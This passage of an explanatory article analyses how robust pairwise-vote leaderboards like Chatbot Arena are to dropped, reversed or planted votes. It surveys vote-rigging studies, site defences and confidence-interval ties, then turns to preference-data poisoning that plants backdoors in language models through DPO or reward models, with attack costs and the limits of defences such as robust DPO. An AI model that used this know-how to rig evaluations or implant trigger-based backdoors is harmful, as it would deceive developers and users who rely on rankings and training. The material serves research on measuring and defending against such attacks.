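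| ATP tennis | – | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | people | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

Dropping two votes from Chatbot Arena made the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4, swap places. In each of those votes, one of the pair had lost to a much weaker model, Vicuna-13b or StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Huang and colleagues asked a newer model, GPT-5.1, to predict which answer a typical user would prefer, and it picked the GPT-4 answer both times. Nothing suggests that anyone planted the votes. They look like the odd judgments that ordinary users sometimes make, and they affect the ranking a lot because they are so surprising.

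Cutoffs lower in the rankings were often just as fragile. On Chatbot Arena, dropping three votes changed which models were in the top five, and dropping one changed the top ten. Changing the top three required dropping 29. Rankings based on AI judges were not consistently more or less fragile than those based on human judges.

MT-bench is the most robust of the language-model datasets by share of votes, and with human judges it is also the most robust by number of votes. It has 80 carefully written questions, and its human judges were mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that better questions and judges explain the result. That may be right, but MT-bench also covers only six models, which makes a near-tie at the top less likely.

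### Small gaps and large datasets

Much of the fragility comes from the small gap between the leader and the models just below it. When Huang and colleagues removed every vote involving the second-placed model from the Chatbot Arena data, the number of votes needed to unseat the leader rose from 2 to 38. Removing the models in second to fifth place raised it to 63, still only about 0.1% of the data.

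More votes do not necessarily make a ranking robust to dropping a small share of them. If A beats B in 51% of their comparisons, dropping 2% of the votes, all of them wins for A, produces a tie, whether there are a hundred votes or a million. With a million votes, the standard error of A's share would be only 0.05 percentage points, so A's lead could not plausibly be due to chance. The share of votes one has to drop depends on the size of the lead, and a larger sample only makes the estimate of that lead more precise.

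The two-vote result also comes from a public sample rather than the live leaderboard. The same share of 3 million votes would be about 100 votes, although the gap between the leaders would change somewhat as the data grew.

Dropping votes at random affects the top rank far less than dropping chosen votes. Huang and colleagues dropped a random 1% of each dataset 100 times. The leader stayed first every time in eight of the nine datasets, and 77 times in the ninth, the human votes from Chatbot Arena.

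### Dropping votes and planting them

The dropping test is useful even when there is no attacker, because it shows whether a conclusion depends on a handful of observations. Only the people who run the site and clean its data could actually drop votes. A poisoner on a voting site is a Huber adversary, who can add votes to outweigh a model's loss but cannot remove the loss.

Dropping or adding a vote moves the scores in proportion to the vote's surprise, |yₙ − pₙ|. Reversing a vote drops it and adds its opposite. The surprises of these two votes always add up to 1, so a reversal has the same effect, to first order, however predictable the original vote was. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that changing the leader on the human Chatbot Arena data took 3 reversed votes, 5 dropped votes or 9 added votes. On MT-bench it took 46 reversed votes or 92 dropped votes, and adding votes did not change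 the leader within their limit of 5% of the data.

The same study measured how much the whole ranking changed. Reversing thirty well-chosen votes on Chatbot Arena lowered the Kendall tau correlation with the original ranking from 1 to about 0.985. With 64 models, that means about 15 of the 2,016 pairs changed order. In terms of the breakdown function, a very small number of votes is enough to change the ranking, but even a few dozen leave most of it intact.

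Two studies from 2025 simulated adding planted votes to about 1.7 million real ones, without touching the live site. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that hundreds of planted votes could raise a model's rank. In an idealised setting, 20,000 votes raised the tested models by about ten places, from an average starting rank of about 92nd of 129, so the result is weak evidence about the top of the list.

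*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) includes the top five models in its simulated attacks. Moving one of them by a single place took between 163 and 3,125 planted votes, and lifting the fifth to first took 3,127. These are tiny shares of the 1.7 million votes overall, but larger shares of the votes on the model being moved. For example, pushing the leader down to second took 557 planted votes, nearly 4% of the 14,514 votes it had. Attackers also have to go through many comparisons in which the target doesn't appear, so moving a model one place took 10,000 to 196,000 interactions with the site.

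### Defences and changes to the site

When that study appeared in January 2025, the people running Chatbot Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. They already had bot detection, limits on how often a user could vote and checks for malicious users, and they were working with the researchers to add logins and CAPTCHAs. According to the study, such measures make an attack much more expensive but cannot rule one out, because a rich enough attacker could hire real people to vote.

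Statistical filters had mixed results. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradict the models' past win rates. The strictest version cut the attackers' gain from about ten places to six or seven. But it also discards honest votes for a weaker model over a stronger one, so strong models appear to win more often than they do and the gaps between scores look too wide. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* tested each user's votes for unusual patterns, which exposed crude attackers but not careful ones. Adding noise to the published scores made careful attackers easier to detect but the leaderboard less accurate.

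Outsiders can do less because the public Arena data do not identify voters, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out. One person may have cast many of the votes, and nobody outside the company can apply a filter that compares voters with one another, such as the one Datar and colleagues designed.

The company has since become more open about its calculations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that its ranking code is public, that it releases part of its data for audits, and that it lists a model only after at least 1,000 votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began in May 2026 to count votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats. It found that these votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat, and it corrected the Bradley–Terry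 fit for both biases. These corrections address the habits of honest voters and are not defences against poisoning.

### Near-equal models, ties and confidence intervals

The models that change places are nearly equal, so the change matters little to someone choosing a chatbot, though it may matter much more to a developer whose model loses first place. A lead of five points on Arena's scale corresponds to winning 50.7% of comparisons, so a user who picks the worse of two such models loses almost nothing.

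A related reply is that the leaderboard already shows the uncertainty. LMArena announced a new ranking method on 14 November 2025. Arena now publishes a rank spread beside each model's position, which is the range from the best to the worst rank that the models' confidence intervals allow. It counts two models as tied if their spreads overlap, so models can tie even when their confidence intervals don't overlap. Suppose the intervals for A, B and C are 10 to 12, 5 to 8 and 7 to 11. A's interval lies wholly above B's, but C's overlaps both, so A could rank first or second and B second or third. Both spreads include second place, so A and B count as tied.

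Huang and colleagues repeated their test on an earlier version of this system, which used the best possible rank and let several models share first place. Changing the top group then took 29 dropped votes instead of 2 for the human data from Chatbot Arena, and 75 instead of 9 for the AI-judged data. The number rose from 28 to 125 on Vision Arena and from 18 to 160 on WebDev Arena, stayed the same on both versions of MT-bench, and fell from 61 to 25 on Search Arena. A fall is possible because a tie rule creates its own boundary, as with bucket rankings, and dropping a few votes can move a model from just outside the top group into it.

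On three of the platforms, including Chatbot Arena with human judges, the top group gained one model. Few readers would call that damage, so using intervals addresses much of the criticism.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tested a harder task, swapping two neighbouring models so that their new intervals did not overlap. This took 13 times as many changes on average as an ordinary swap, but only 12 reversed votes for the models ranked 22nd and 23rd on Chatbot Arena. A rough calculation from the width of such intervals suggests that this is possible only if one of the two models had no more than a few hundred votes. Arena's present minimum of 1,000 votes should prevent that case.

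Confidence intervals are less helpful against deliberate poisoning. They show how much the scores would vary if the site drew a new random sample of votes from the same population, but planted votes come from a different population. Extra votes also tend to narrow the intervals, whoever casts them, so a large enough attack would give its target a wrong score with a narrow interval.

The number of ties also depends on what the analyst assumes about the data. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimated how many models share the top tier on each of five versions of SWE-bench, a test of programming tasks. Treating the tasks as independent gave estimates of 4 to 13 models, depending on the version. Many tasks come from the same software project, and accounting for this reduced the largest top tier from 13 models to 4. Votes from the same person can also depend on one another, but the public Arena data do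 not show which votes came from the same person.

### Poisoned preference data

Developers also use pairwise votes to train language models. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to score answers so that the differences in score match their choices, usually by the Bradley–Terry formula. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Both methods produce a trained model rather than a published ranking with ties, so a poisoner succeeds by changing how the model behaves.

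Experiments have found that poisoning a small share of preference data can affect the trained model. *SAFER* (2025) cites work by Pathmanathan and colleagues in which poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a harmful backdoor through DPO. It also cites attacks by Wu and colleagues that reversed only 0.3% of the labels and got past conventional defences. Rando and Tramèr needed to poison 5% of the data to plant a universal backdoor, ten times the share in the DPO attack, perhaps because their poison had to work through a reward model before it reached the language model.

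Some backdoors change a model's behavior without making it dangerous. In an attack called RankPoison, reversed labels made the model write unusually long answers whenever a trigger word appeared. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes this attack and PoisonBench, a set of tests covering many models. In PoisonBench, the effect of poisoning grew log-linearly with the poisoned share of the data, with no sign of a threshold below which poison has no effect.

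Theoretical results are more reassuring, at least about attackers who want to control everything the model does. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) studies how many comparisons an attacker must add to make training produce a chosen policy, meaning a complete rule for how the model answers. According to Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), this number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. Their own paper, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studies attackers who reverse labels instead of adding comparisons.

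Yang and colleagues analyse DPO for a simple class of models in which a fixed list of features describes each answer and training adjusts only the features' weights. Reversing a label changes the gradient of the loss by β times the difference between the two answers' features, where β is a constant the developer chooses. This change doesn't depend on the current weights, for the same reason that a reversed leaderboard vote is equally effective whether or not the original vote was a surprise. The feature vectors have length at most 1, so one reversal can change the gradient by at most 2β.

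A lower bound on the attack follows at once. Let g be the gradient of the clean loss at the weights the attacker wants. Training will settle there only if the reversed labels cancel g, which takes at least

‖g‖ / (2β)

reversals. For example, take β = 0.1 and 10,000 comparisons that contribute an average gradient of length 0.01 at the target. Then ‖g‖ is 100 and the attacker must reverse at least 500 labels, or 5%. With 100,000 similar comparisons the minimum is 5,000, again 5%. If the attacker can reverse fewer labels than the bound requires, the calculation certifies that they cannot reach that target exactly. A version of the bound that allows for a small miss subtracts the permitted error from ‖g‖.

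The certificate covers one target at a time, and it is weakest for backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally on almost every prompt in the clean data, so those comparisons do little to counteract the backdoor. The gradient g is then small, and the bound does not rule out an attack with few reversals. This fits the DPO result of Pathmanathan and colleagues, in which poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a backdoor. When developers train a whole language model, its features also change, so the effect of reversing a label is no longer constant.

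Several methods try to make training itself robust. *SAFER* lists filters named COBRA, fDPO and InfoRM, which look for bad comparisons by rules of thumb or by combining several models. Nguyen and colleagues mention changes to the DPO loss that allow for wrong labels. One of these, robust DPO, comes with a guarantee. It assumes that each label is wrong with a known probability ε below one half, independently of the others. If ℓ(o) is the loss for the observed label and ℓ(−o) the loss for its opposite, robust DPO minimises

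[(1 − ε)ℓ(o) − εℓ(−o)] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the random errors, this equals the loss on the true label, so the errors no longer bias training. They still make it noisier, by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε) in the guarantee, or 1.25 when 10% of labels are wrong. But a poisoner does not choose which labels to flip at random. If they reverse every comparison that contains a trigger and leave the rest alone, the overall error rate may be well below 1%, even though it is 100% on prompts with the trigger. A correction based on the overall rate will then barely change what the model learns on those prompts.
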